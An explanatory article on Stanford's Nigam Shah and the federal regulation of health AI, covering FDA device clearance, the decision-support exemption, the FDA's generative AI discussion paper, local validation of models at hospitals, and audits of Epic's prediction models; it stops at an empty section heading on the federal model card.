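# Nigam Shah on the FDA and federal regulation of health AI

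## Nigam Shah and the federal rules for health AI

Nigam Shah is a professor of medicine and of biomedical data science at Stanford University and the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system. He takes part in the American debate over who should check medical AI before and after it reaches patients. The two federal agencies that matter most in that debate are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software that legally counts as a medical device, and a much smaller health IT office, usually called ONC, which certifies the software that holds patients' records. Hospitals themselves have to judge much of what these agencies don't cover, and doing so is part of Shah's job at Stanford.

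### Shah's work and interests

Shah qualified as a doctor in India and meant to become an orthopaedic surgeon, but a family friend persuaded him to try a PhD in the United States first. He wrote his thesis on a reasoning engine for yeast biology, then moved to Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher and stayed. He became Stanford Health Care's first chief data scientist on March 1, 2022. According to Armitage (2022), in *Stanford Health Care appoints inaugural chief data scientist*, the position is under the chief information officer and covers patient care, research and administration. On the podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds (2024), Shah said his job was "to bring AI into clinical use safely, ethically, and cost effectively."

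On the same podcast, Shah suggested taking a few hundred companies that sell medical AI and adding up the market each believes it has. He said he would not be surprised if the total exceeded the entire cost of American health care. He also described a Stanford pilot, which his team supported but did not run, in which the language model GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' messages for a human to review. The amount of work hardly changed, but the clinicians felt happier and less burdened. He told Armitage that a hospital should accept that it ought not to use AI at all in some situations. He said he wanted an algorithm to support every decision, but not to make every decision.

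Shah also has commercial and organisational interests in how the rules turn out. He told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that he had spun out three companies before he took the hospital job. According to his web page, Shah Lab's *Dr. Nigam H. Shah, MBBS, PhD*, the three have raised a combined total of over $100 million. One of them, Atropos Health, grew out of a service he created at Stanford in 2018 to give clinicians summaries of patient outcomes on request. That service is close to the kind of software whose legal status the FDA has been revising. The Org's *Nigam Shah* lists him as a co-founder of another company, Prealize Health, and Arsenal Capital's *Nigam Shah* lists him as a senior adviser to that investment firm.

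He is also a co-founder of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and hospital group that has promoted independent testing laboratories. According to Stanford University's *Nigam Shah*, he sits on CHAI's board of directors. Some of these interests conflict. Someone who starts health software companies would normally gain from light regulation, whereas a hospital's chief data scientist has to find the staff and money for any testing that regulators leave undone. A founder of CHAI also has a stake in whether outside testing bodies become widely used. These interests don't determine whether his arguments are good, but readers should know about them first.

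To find out what Shah thinks about federal regulation, one has to piece it together from journal papers, interviews and a joint comment to the FDA. Much of this he wrote or signed with other people. Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024), in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, put forward a policy proposal in the medical journal JAMA, with Shah as first author among many. The comment to the FDA dates from October 19, 2026, and answers the agency's request for views on generative AI devices. Sixteen Stanford scholars signed it, in alphabetical order, so the list of names gives no hint of which parts are Shah's. (He did not sign an earlier comment, Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which is about chatbots that people use as therapists.)

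Shah has written more about testing than about FDA law. The podcast interview is typical, discussing AI in hospitals for most of an hour without mentioning the FDA. Shah does mention the 21st Century Cures Act, the 2016 law that changed the FDA's authority over software, but he brings it up because it gives patients easier access to their own data.

### How software becomes a medical device

The FDA has authority over AI in medicine only when a product meets the definition of a "device" in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. For software, this depends on intended use, meaning the purpose the maker declares. According to *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center brief by Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. A program that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably not qualify, but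 if it also suggests diagnoses, that function may be a device.

Makers can influence whether the FDA reviews their products. Sandalow and colleagues report that some companies avoid explicit medical claims, or present a product as a general wellness tool, to avoid FDA oversight. A company that goes through review must state the product's intended use and its "indications for use", the conditions, patients and settings the product is meant for. FDA staff then judge safety and effectiveness against that statement.

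What the review involves depends on risk. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and most AI devices so far have landed in Class II. There are three main routes to market:

- **510(k).** The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market (the "predicate"), comparing intended use, technological characteristics and performance. This is the fastest and commonest route, and it often requires no clinical trial.
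- **De Novo.** This is for a new kind of product of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The FDA creates a new device type and sets special controls for it.
- **Premarket approval.** This is for Class III devices. The maker has to supply robust clinical evidence, and few AI products have gone this way.

Strictly speaking, the FDA "clears" a 510(k) device and "approves" only a device that has gone through premarket approval. Press reports of hundreds of "FDA-approved" AI tools are mostly about clearances. People also very commonly use "device clearance" loosely to cover all three routes.

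FDA staff assess a device at one moment and expect it to change little afterwards, which is an awkward fit for software that its maker keeps updating. Significant changes generally need a new submission. Congress eased this requirement in 2022 by letting makers file a "predetermined change control plan", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without another review.

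The FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised since 1995, which it compiles from publicly available information. Sandalow and colleagues counted over 1,250 entries in July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024. By June 2026 the Congressional Research Service put the figure at about 1,450. The FDA updated the list again on September 4, 2026, according to its log *CDRH New* (2026), and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 devices that month. None of the listed devices uses generative AI or runs on a large language model (a model trained on text that writes text in response to open-ended requests). In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on how it should handle devices that do.

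In July 2025, radiology made up 77 percent of the list, cardiovascular devices 9 percent and neurology 4 percent. Radiology's share is presumably so large partly because radiologists took up AI early. It is also large because software that reads medical images cannot use the exemption that Congress created in 2016.

### The exemption for decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. The category is broad enough to take in a pop-up about a drug allergy and a model that predicts heart failure. In the Cures Act, Congress took several sorts of software out of the device definition, among them administrative software and electronic patient records. It took out some decision support too, provided that the software meets all four of these conditions:

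1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
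4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

This is quite close to Shah's distinction between supporting a decision and making it. The conditions can treat similar information differently. Software that uses a single laboratory blood glucose result can be exempt because the result counts as medical information, but software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because the stream counts as a pattern. Software that makes recommendations to patients does not qualify for this exemption. Congress also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services return a software function to FDA oversight, after notice and comment, if the Secretary finds it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

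Most of the dispute since then has been about how the FDA reads these conditions. The agency sets out its reading in guidance, which is not binding, though developers take some risk in ignoring it. In September 2022 it published a strict version. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* noted that various types of software that had looked exempt under a 2019 draft no longer qualified. According to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), the FDA now held that exempt software must offer the clinician information and options, must not give a specific diagnostic or treatment output, and must not support time-critical decisions. The National Law Review pointed out that a risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific output, and that the agency had left "time-critical" undefined. TechTarget reported that the tools the FDA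 named as devices included predictors of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), patient deterioration and heart failure hospitalisation.

Critics thought the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. The statute uses the plural "recommendations," and the agency had relied on that plural to require a list of options, even where good practice allowed only one. According to Sandalow and colleagues, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb warned that developers might stop building advanced but low-risk AI into electronic records for fear of triggering FDA oversight.

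The FDA loosened its guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. The main change is that the agency now intends not to enforce the device requirements (a policy called "enforcement discretion") for software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) uses examples to show which software the FDA regulates as a device. Software that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. Software that lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs for a doctor, based on the patient's cholesterol levels and demographics, is not a device as long as the doctor can review the basis for the list. The FDA applies enforcement discretion to a tool that recommends one particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent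 hospital stays and past antibiotics. It does the same for a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from factors such as smoking status and blood pressure, but if the tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it is subject to full oversight. The FDA treats urgent cases differently because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when nobody has time to check.

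Commentators disagreed about how big a change this was. Sumant Ranji, a physician who directs a centre on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, thought it significant. In *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements*, he expected wider use of generative AI at the bedside and noted that some of the examples outside full oversight, such as choosing antibiotics or intravenous fluids, can be urgent in a hospital. Goodman and Morgan (2026) warned in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that many generative tools that probably needed FDA sign-off before could now reach clinics without it. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), found no fundamental deregulatory shift, because the FDA had kept its reading of the statute on single recommendations and had only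 moved the rule on time-critical software from one condition to another.

Covington seems right about the legal text. A single-answer tool is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcement by revising a document that it issued without a formal comment period. But for a company deciding whether to sell such a tool this year, the practical difference between "exempt" and "not enforced" may be small.

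The guidance does not explain how a language-model chatbot for clinicians could meet the condition about independent review. Covington calls the guidance silent on AI, which is nearly true, though the FDA does name machine-learning techniques among the methods a maker might describe to users. One of the FDA's examples suggests that the condition is a real constraint. In it, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software counts as a device because the maker has not disclosed enough about the inputs, the mix of cases or the variables behind each recommendation for a clinician to tell whether the results would generalise.

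### The health IT office

ONC is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, now formally ASTP/ONC, within the Department of Health and Human Services. It writes criteria for electronic health record software and oversees a programme that certifies products against them, but it does not review medical devices. Vendors enter the programme voluntarily, but hospitals need certified records to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, so companies that want to sell records to them have a strong reason to take part. This incentive gives ONC its power. It can attach conditions to the certificate, including a rule on what vendors disclose about predictive models, and a vendor that breaks them can lose the certificate. These conditions don't bind a hospital that builds a sepsis model from its own data and runs it on its own patients, because the hospital has not asked ONC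 to certify anything. ONC may also lose some of its power over vendors. Ranji reports that under a proposed rule, HTI-5, decision support software would no longer need ONC certification.

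## What device clearance can and cannot show

When the FDA clears a device, it accepts the maker's evidence for the use that the maker declared. The case that a hospital needs more than this before it runs a language model on its patients has four premises:

1. The FDA reviews a product against a stated use.
2. People can use an LLM for far more than its maker states.
3. Whether a tool helps patients depends on what people do with its output.
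4. Models and patients change after the review.

Shah himself has made only part of this case. He has argued at some length that benefit depends on what happens after the output, and he has touched on how broad LLMs are. The points about stated use and change come from others, including the FDA.

### The four premises

By law, the FDA reviews a device against its stated use, and nobody in this debate disputes that. This kind of review works well for a program that detects bleeding on head scans, because the maker can run it on several hundred scans with known answers and count the mistakes.

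An LLM has no such list of inputs and right answers. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's view that these tools may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and give different outputs to similar prompts. The usual method is to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency thinks the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical."

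Shah's remarks on broad models were about cost. He told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that he did not need a model that answers patients' messages "to also draw me a picture of a unicorn," and would happily give up that ability for a model that cost a tenth as much. He also asked why medicine did not build specialist models. Though he didn't say so, such models would also be easier to regulate, because a model that can only summarise records has something close to a single intended use. It would still have to handle whatever doctors had typed into those records.

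Shah used a thought experiment on the podcast to discuss benefit. A doctor gets 200 messages a day from patients and spends an hour every night answering them. An AI tool then answers them all perfectly. The doctor has an hour free each night, but patients get the same replies as before, no additional patient gets care, and the hospital has to pay for the tool. Shah called this an enormous gain in efficiency with little or no gain in productivity. He acknowledged that a happier doctor who doesn't quit is worth something.

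Shah's slides for his talk *What it takes to do good AI in healthcare* give a more clinical example, about a very small tumour. They list the risk that a lesion is malignant, the risk that the cancer has spread, and the question of whether to operate on the neck. A model could estimate both risks correctly and still leave the surgeon no surer whether to operate.

The thought experiment has limited bearing on the FDA, whose staff don't judge whether a hospital gets value for money. A safe tool that frees up no appointments is a poor purchase, but not a failure of clearance. The argument does apply to clearance when the tool's benefit is supposed to be medical. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, gave an example in Stanford HAI's *How Can We Better Regulate Health AI?* (2024). Detection software makes work for its users, who have to check the false alarms and follow up the true ones. Its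 accuracy on a test set doesn't show whether they will manage to do that work.

In July 2024 radiologists could choose from over 600 cleared algorithms, which Langlotz said were known not to generalise well to new populations. Many buyers could not tell whether a product would work in their own practice, which is the main reason for local validation. With LLMs the software may also change, because many makers build on another company's model, which that company can update.

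So three of the four premises apply to scan readers as much as to chatbots. Only the open-endedness is new.

None of this is an argument for a weaker FDA. Shah co-authored an October 2025 report in JAMA whose key recommendations, as listed in Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*, include expanded FDA oversight and better tools to measure effectiveness in clinical settings. The report had more than 50 co-authors and, according to Handler (2025), drew on a summit of more than sixty experts.

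### What Shah said about LLMs in 2023

Shah, Entwistle and Pfeffer published *Creation and Adoption of Large Language Models in Medicine* in JAMA in 2023. Shah explained its argument on the podcast, which came out in May 2024 but was recorded when ChatGPT was about a year old.

A language model learns to predict which words come next. Shah gave the example of asking an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It might reply "explain gravity to a six-year-old," since that is a plausible next line. People then had to show the model good answers, or pick the best of several, until it did what they wanted, a step called instruction tuning.

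Shah complained that nobody had done the equivalent for medicine. The models had learned from general text, and their tuning did not include clinical requests. Hospitals then gave a model a patient's record and asked for a summary, although "no human taught it what a good summary looks like."

One host asked whether anybody outside OpenAI knew that GPT-4 had never seen patient records. Shah immediately conceded that he could be sure only about public models such as Llama. The other host objected that hospitals keep records largely for billing, so a model trained on them would pick up the habits of the health care business. Shah answered that a model could be taught "care as it should be, not care as it is" by starting with textbooks and guidelines and then adding carefully chosen records.

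Models trained on patient records now exist. Shah co-authored a January 2026 commentary in Nature Medicine on models that generate plausible patient timelines of diagnoses, drugs and test results, which Becker's Hospital Review covered in *Healthcare hasn’t reached its ‘MedGPT moment’*. He and his co-authors thought these models were about as advanced as ChatGPT's predecessors between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

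Medical LLMs have begun to make decisions and carry out tasks as well as write text. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) describes a shift in research from single-task models to LLM-based agents that handle complex clinical workflows. According to Stanford HAI's *Healthcare AI Policy*, Utah announced a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians checking its decisions at first.

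Shah's point about defining a good summary is the part of his complaint that has lasted. Someone has to decide what a good summary contains before anyone can test for it, and regulators need that decision as much as developers do.

### What the published tests measured

Bedi and colleagues, including Shah, published a systematic review in JAMA of 519 studies that tested medical LLMs. Only 5 percent of the evaluations used real patient data, and the most common kind of test was a medical exam. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* compares relying on such exams to judging someone's driving from a written test on traffic rules.

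A regulator could infer from the review that LLMs often get medical facts right. It could infer very little about whether they handle real patient records well or badly, with their copied paragraphs and contradictory drug lists, because hardly anyone had tested this. The review also covers only published studies, and a company that applies for clearance may have better data of its own.

The review is about two years old, but a January 2026 report from the ARISE network, which Shah did not lead, describes a similar problem. According to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026), many claims of physician-level performance still rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled evaluations that leave out the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care.

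MedHELM is Stanford's attempt to do better. It adapts HELM, a general framework that Stanford researchers built in 2022 to test language models, to medical tasks. It is meant to measure how well models do the work clinicians actually do, preferably using real clinical data. In an article of October 19, 2026, listed by Stanford HAI, Shah and his colleague Jonathan Chen write that they have spent three years building "progressively harder, more realistic benchmarks for medical AI."

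If this work succeeds, regulators could learn much more about a product before it goes on sale than they can from exam scores. But a benchmark of this sort scores the model's output, not what the doctor does with it. For agents, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather want benchmarks to cover the reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources, since an agent can reach a good final answer in a bad way.

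### An example: summarising a patient's record

Suppose a company sells a model that reads a patient's record and writes a one-page summary for the doctor who admits that patient to hospital. The company seeks clearance for exactly this use, although the tool might be exempt from review as decision support.

Before the sale, the company could collect 500 real records from several hospitals and have clinicians agree on what each summary must contain. It could then count the diagnoses the model invents and the drugs it leaves out. It could also run every record ten times to see how much the summaries vary, and compare the results for older and younger patients. Good results on these tests would be valuable.

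A perfect test result would also be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose all 500 records mention a serious allergy and the model includes it every time. When a test has no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. For 500 cases, that limit is 0.6 percent. If hospitals use the tool for 100,000 such patients a year, it could still miss as many as 600 allergies.

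The company can shrink that number with a bigger test. A bigger test of the same kind would still miss the following:

- **Other uses.** The doctor types a follow-up question, such as whether to stop a blood thinner. Nobody tested the model on that. (The company could block follow-up questions, at the price of a less useful product.)
- **Changed habits.** The doctor comes to trust the summaries and stops opening the full record, so errors that a careful reader would have caught go through.
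- **Different records.** A hospital that was not in the test fills its records with scanned letters from other clinics.
- **Updates.** The supplier of the underlying model replaces it with a new version, which writes more fluently and drops different details.
- **No benefit.** The summaries are accurate, and doctors take just as long to admit a patient.

A company could catch some of the changes in doctors' habits before selling a tool if it tested how doctors work with the tool instead of testing the tool alone. The FDA has been considering similar approaches.

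### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026, and stresses that it is only a discussion paper. Many people had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper leaves open whether the ideas in it fall within the FDA's legal powers. For earlier kinds of AI device, the agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years later.

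The FDA suggests rating the risk of each device function on two axes. The first is what the function does, and the second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels for the first axis: the function informs without directing anyone, directs an action, acts under a health professional's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the same output may also carry a different risk for a patient than for a doctor, or for a generalist than for a specialist.

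The record summary only informs, so it looks harmless on the first axis, but the FDA adds that such information can still be risky if users cannot independently tell whether it is correct. Doctors would have to read the whole record to check the summary, and they want a summary because they have no time to do that. On that reasoning, the summary belongs higher on the scale than it first appears.

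Covington points out that the FDA did not say which generative tools are devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the two axes relate to the existing Classes I, II and III.

For its review of devices before sale, the FDA borrowed from the way doctors qualify. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency reasons that nobody can test a device on every possible case, just as nobody can test a medical student on every one. Lenz lists the elements of this competency model as training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

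The assessment would have two parts. In "benchmarking," the maker would use well-defined, reusable tests to check whether the device avoids dangerous behaviour, can do its task, and keeps doing it across the conditions it is likely to meet. Devices that act as agents would face additional tests. In "clinical confirmation," the maker would check the device in real or realistic use. The options include running it on past patients' data, running it in the background in a clinic ("shadow deployment"), having it interact with standardised patients, asking clinicians to judge its outputs, and conducting a full prospective study.

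The maker would have to test the finished product throughout. According to Wilson Sonsini, a good score for the underlying model would seldom be enough, because prompts, safeguards and the user interface all affect how the product performs.

This partly answers the case against clearance. The FDA asks whether to sometimes judge the human and the AI as a team, and whether to compare the result with the care patients would get without the device. The summary tool's maker might compare doctors who have the summary with doctors who have only the record and the same few minutes. That would test at least the clinical part of Shah's point about benefit. But the FDA has not said which devices would need such a study, and a cheaper method might not answer the question. A background run, for example, cannot show how doctors react to summaries they never see.

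The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. Examiners can infer a lot from a student's answers because they have long experience of how people who pass such exams later behave. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that passes, and its next version may behave differently.

Lenz's complaint is more practical. She considers the two parts essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. She thinks the FDA skipped the earlier question of how makers should write design requirements, which determine the pass marks, for a device that keeps changing and whose outputs vary. Shah said something similar about summaries. If nobody has specified what makes a summary good, a company can choose a pass mark that its own product meets.

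The FDA asks whether it could accept more premarket uncertainty in return for more postmarket monitoring. It describes three monitoring methods. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The maker could also watch for declining performance as patients, data or components change. The FDA also asks whether another AI system could do some of the supervision, and who would then evaluate that system.

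For the summary tool, repeated benchmarks should catch a bad update, and clinicians who compare summaries with records should catch allergies that the summaries omit. Neither check would show that doctors had stopped reading the record. Lenz recalls that earlier FDA guidance already said data collected after a sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to act on this.

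A device maker that builds on another company's LLM often cannot tell the FDA how that company trained the model. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary "master files," which would let the LLM's developer send confidential information directly to the agency. Device makers could refer to this information with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show safety and effectiveness independently.

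On the podcast, Shah said of GPT-4's training data, "They won't tell us." Master files might let the FDA find out what the data is, but a hospital's data scientist still wouldn't know, because the files are confidential.

### The responses

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but asks the agency not to apply them to software that is not legally a device. Shah and 15 others signed the Stanford comment, which is listed by Stanford HAI and dated the last day of the comment period.

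People who defend FDA review usually argue that it helps, without claiming that it resolves every question. Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf, all then at the FDA, argued in JAMA in 2024 that strong oversight by the agency protects both patients and the industry. MedTech Dive reported that an FDA speaker made a similar argument at the agency's first advisory meeting on digital health, saying that regulation makes people more likely to apply these technologies effectively, consistently and fairly.

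Langlotz made a commercial argument for regulation in 2024. Developers tend to treat it as an obstacle, he said, but they are fortunate to have a neutral party checking that their systems are safe and effective, since other industries have lost public trust for lack of standards. In the same interview, he said that cleared algorithms perform worse at new sites. The two views are compatible, because a hospital that tests a product on its own patients is still better off if someone has already removed the products that don't work anywhere, and few hospitals could do this themselves.

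Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so an FDA test of clinical competence, modelled on a doctor's training and licence, looks rather like the agency taking on the states' role.

If Lenz is right that the competency tests are ordinary device testing under a new name, the FDA can probably run them under current law. She thinks the premarket proposals appear to fit existing processes, but she is less sure about the monitoring proposals, which may need new authority. If they do, the FDA could relax its premarket requirements before it could enforce the monitoring meant to make up for the change.

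## Testing at each hospital and what vendors must disclose

Shah's most direct published statement on testing is a two-page letter in Nature Medicine, on which he is the last of six authors. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that a hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and keep testing it for as long as it stays in use. The letter contains no new data. A preprint from May 2023 had the blunter title *All models are local*.

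### External and local validation

Developers normally test a prediction model first on patients from the same source as the training data, then on data from elsewhere, which is called external validation. Someone should then study whether the model helps in real care, but Youssef and colleagues point out that this rarely happens, so external validation is usually the last test before a hospital buys the model.

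They think it is a poor final test. Researchers tend to pick external datasets because they can get them, and the patients in them may not resemble the buyer's. Many models also use what the letter calls operational inputs, such as the hour at which a doctor ordered a blood test, which describe how a hospital delivers care rather than the patient's condition. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, "one would have to question how that was possible." Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give similar reasons in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Patients and measurement methods differ between places, and both change over time.

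Local validation means testing on the patients and in the workflow of the health system that will use the model. The letter describes how to do it before launch. The hospital runs the model on past records, then runs it in "silent mode," where it records the outputs, hides them from clinicians, and compares them with what happened to the patients. It then tunes the model on data from this phase. After launch it repeats the checks, because patients and practices change over time. *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money, Turns Out To Require a Lot of Expensive Humans* (Tahir, 2025), a KFF Health News article, gives an example from the University of Pennsylvania, where an algorithm prompted cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients at high risk of dying. It got 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic, and staff found out through a routine check.

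The letter omits two difficulties with the recipe. A hospital that tunes a model on its silent-phase data needs fresh data to test it, or the test will overstate the model's performance. And if the model is a cleared device, tuning it at each site may produce versions the FDA hasn't reviewed, unless the FDA has accepted a change plan from the maker that covers the tuning.

According to the letter, local validation also shows whether a model is useful. Testing in silent mode can't show this because clinicians never see the output. Only the checks after launch can, and by then the hospital is already using the model on patients.

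The best-known case in this debate is a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. At Michigan the figure was 63 percent, and the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. According to Youssef and colleagues, Epic announced after such criticism that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

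The title of the Michigan study calls it an external validation, but it was also a local one, since Michigan tested the model on its own patients. One hospital's local test is external evidence for all the others if it publishes the result. So "replaced" is too strong a word. A hospital choosing between five products can't run all five in silent mode, but it can at least use published results from elsewhere to decide which ones to drop.

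Other researchers still support external validation for roughly that reason. *From bedside to bench*, a paper on getting predictive AI into practice, calls it essential for any tool intended for use beyond the place that built it, but accepts that no tool is ever fully validated and that testing has to continue. According to *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a hospital that builds a model only for itself can start with past records, local tests and a silent run, but testing across institutions becomes particularly important when the model is meant for use elsewhere. Most commercial products are, so their makers should do both kinds of testing. Shah and his co-authors have a stronger case for their narrower claim that passing an external test doesn't settle whether a model will work at the next hospital.

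### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model has a sensitivity of 80 percent, meaning it raises an alert for 80 of every 100 patients who have a condition. Its specificity is 90 percent, so it wrongly flags 10 of every 100 patients who don't have the condition. Two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients. The condition affects 10 percent of the patients at Hospital A and 2 percent at Hospital B.

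| | Hospital A (10%) | Hospital B (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of those) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of those) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

The general formula, with *p* for the share of patients who have the condition, is:

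share of correct alerts = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The model is identical in both hospitals and makes errors at the same rates, but staff find about one false alarm for every real case in Hospital A and six in Hospital B. Six may be tolerable if an alert means that a nurse takes a second look, but probably not if it means a biopsy. An FDA reviewer can confirm the 80 and the 90, and can judge the model for a stated population, but one clearance can't establish whether the alerts are worth acting on in both hospitals.

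Each hospital needs to run its own test because a model's sensitivity and specificity can change from one hospital to another. If only the prevalence of the condition changed, a hospital that knew its own rate could easily calculate how many alerts would be correct, and the FDA could make vendors print a table like this one on the label. At Michigan, the sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33 percent and a specificity of 83 percent. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of hospital stays, and only 12 percent of the alerts were correct, which nobody could have calculated from Epic's figures.

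### Stanford's own procedure

Stanford Health Care's data science team, which Shah leads, reviews AI tools through what it calls a FURM assessment, for "fair, useful and reliable models." Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), with Shah among them, describe the procedure in *Standing on FURM Ground*. It has these parts:

1. An ethical review, in which the team looks for conflicts between what the tool is built to achieve and what the people affected by it value.
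2. A simulation of how useful the tool would be, given the model's output, the rule for acting on it and the number of staff available to act.
3. A financial projection, to see whether the hospital could afford to keep the tool running.
4. A check that the hospital's IT systems can support it.
5. A plan for introducing it.
6. A plan for monitoring and evaluating it afterwards.

The simulation goes furthest beyond ordinary accuracy testing. Suppose Hospital B in the example has enough nurses to follow up only 50 of its 114 alerts. If they pick at random, they will reach about 7 of the 20 patients who have the condition, although the model flagged 16. A better model would help a little, but more nurses or a rule that puts the highest risks first might help much more. This example adds numbers to the idea in Shah's thought experiment about the doctor's messages.

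The team assessed six tools, some clinical and some operational. The number of patients each would affect ranged from a few dozen to tens of thousands a year. Two had moved on to planning and implementation by the time the paper came out. The other four did not necessarily fail, since a hospital can leave a sound tool waiting for money or staff. The paper can't show that the procedure leads to better decisions, because the people who designed the procedure wrote the paper and there was no comparison hospital that went without it.

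An earlier Stanford study shows more concretely what a local test can find. *Considerations in the Reliability and Fairness Audits of Predictive Models for Advance Care Planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, again including Shah, 2022) compared Epic's end-of-life model with one that Stanford had built. Both were meant to identify patients with whom doctors should discuss future care. The researchers judged the models against doctors' answers when asked whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a set time.

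When either model flagged a patient, the doctors agreed at least 76 percent of the time, but Epic's model missed many more patients. On the general hospital wards, it found 20 percent of the patients the doctors were worried about, while Stanford's found 69 percent. Among cancer inpatients, the figures were 27 and 89 percent. Stanford's model also flagged far more people, 75 percent of the cancer inpatients compared with Epic's 21 percent, which would mean more conversations for the doctors. The audit couldn't determine which model was better without knowing how many conversations the doctors had time for. It also measured agreement with doctors, who can be wrong about which patients will die.

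### What one vendor's documents contained

A hospital that wants to test a product has to know what the product is for, who was in the training data and how the maker tested it. Only the vendor can provide much of this information. *Assessment of adherence to reporting guidelines by commonly used clinical prediction models* (Lu, Callahan, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a study from Shah's group, examined how much of it Epic disclosed.

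The researchers collected 15 published guidelines on what a report about a clinical model should contain. Together, the guidelines listed 220 distinct items. The researchers then read the "model briefs" that Epic gives its customers for 12 models in use and marked which items each brief covered. The median completion rate was 39 percent.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because no single guideline asks for all 220 items. A vendor could follow one guideline faithfully and still score badly against the merged list. Epic's briefs did cover most of the items that the guidelines asked for most often. Lu and colleagues thought the important gaps were in information about reliability and fairness, which a hospital needs to guess whether a model will work well on its own patients. The study examined documents and didn't test whether the models worked. The researchers sent their findings to Epic,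 which updated its documents in response.

### The federal model card, and its removal

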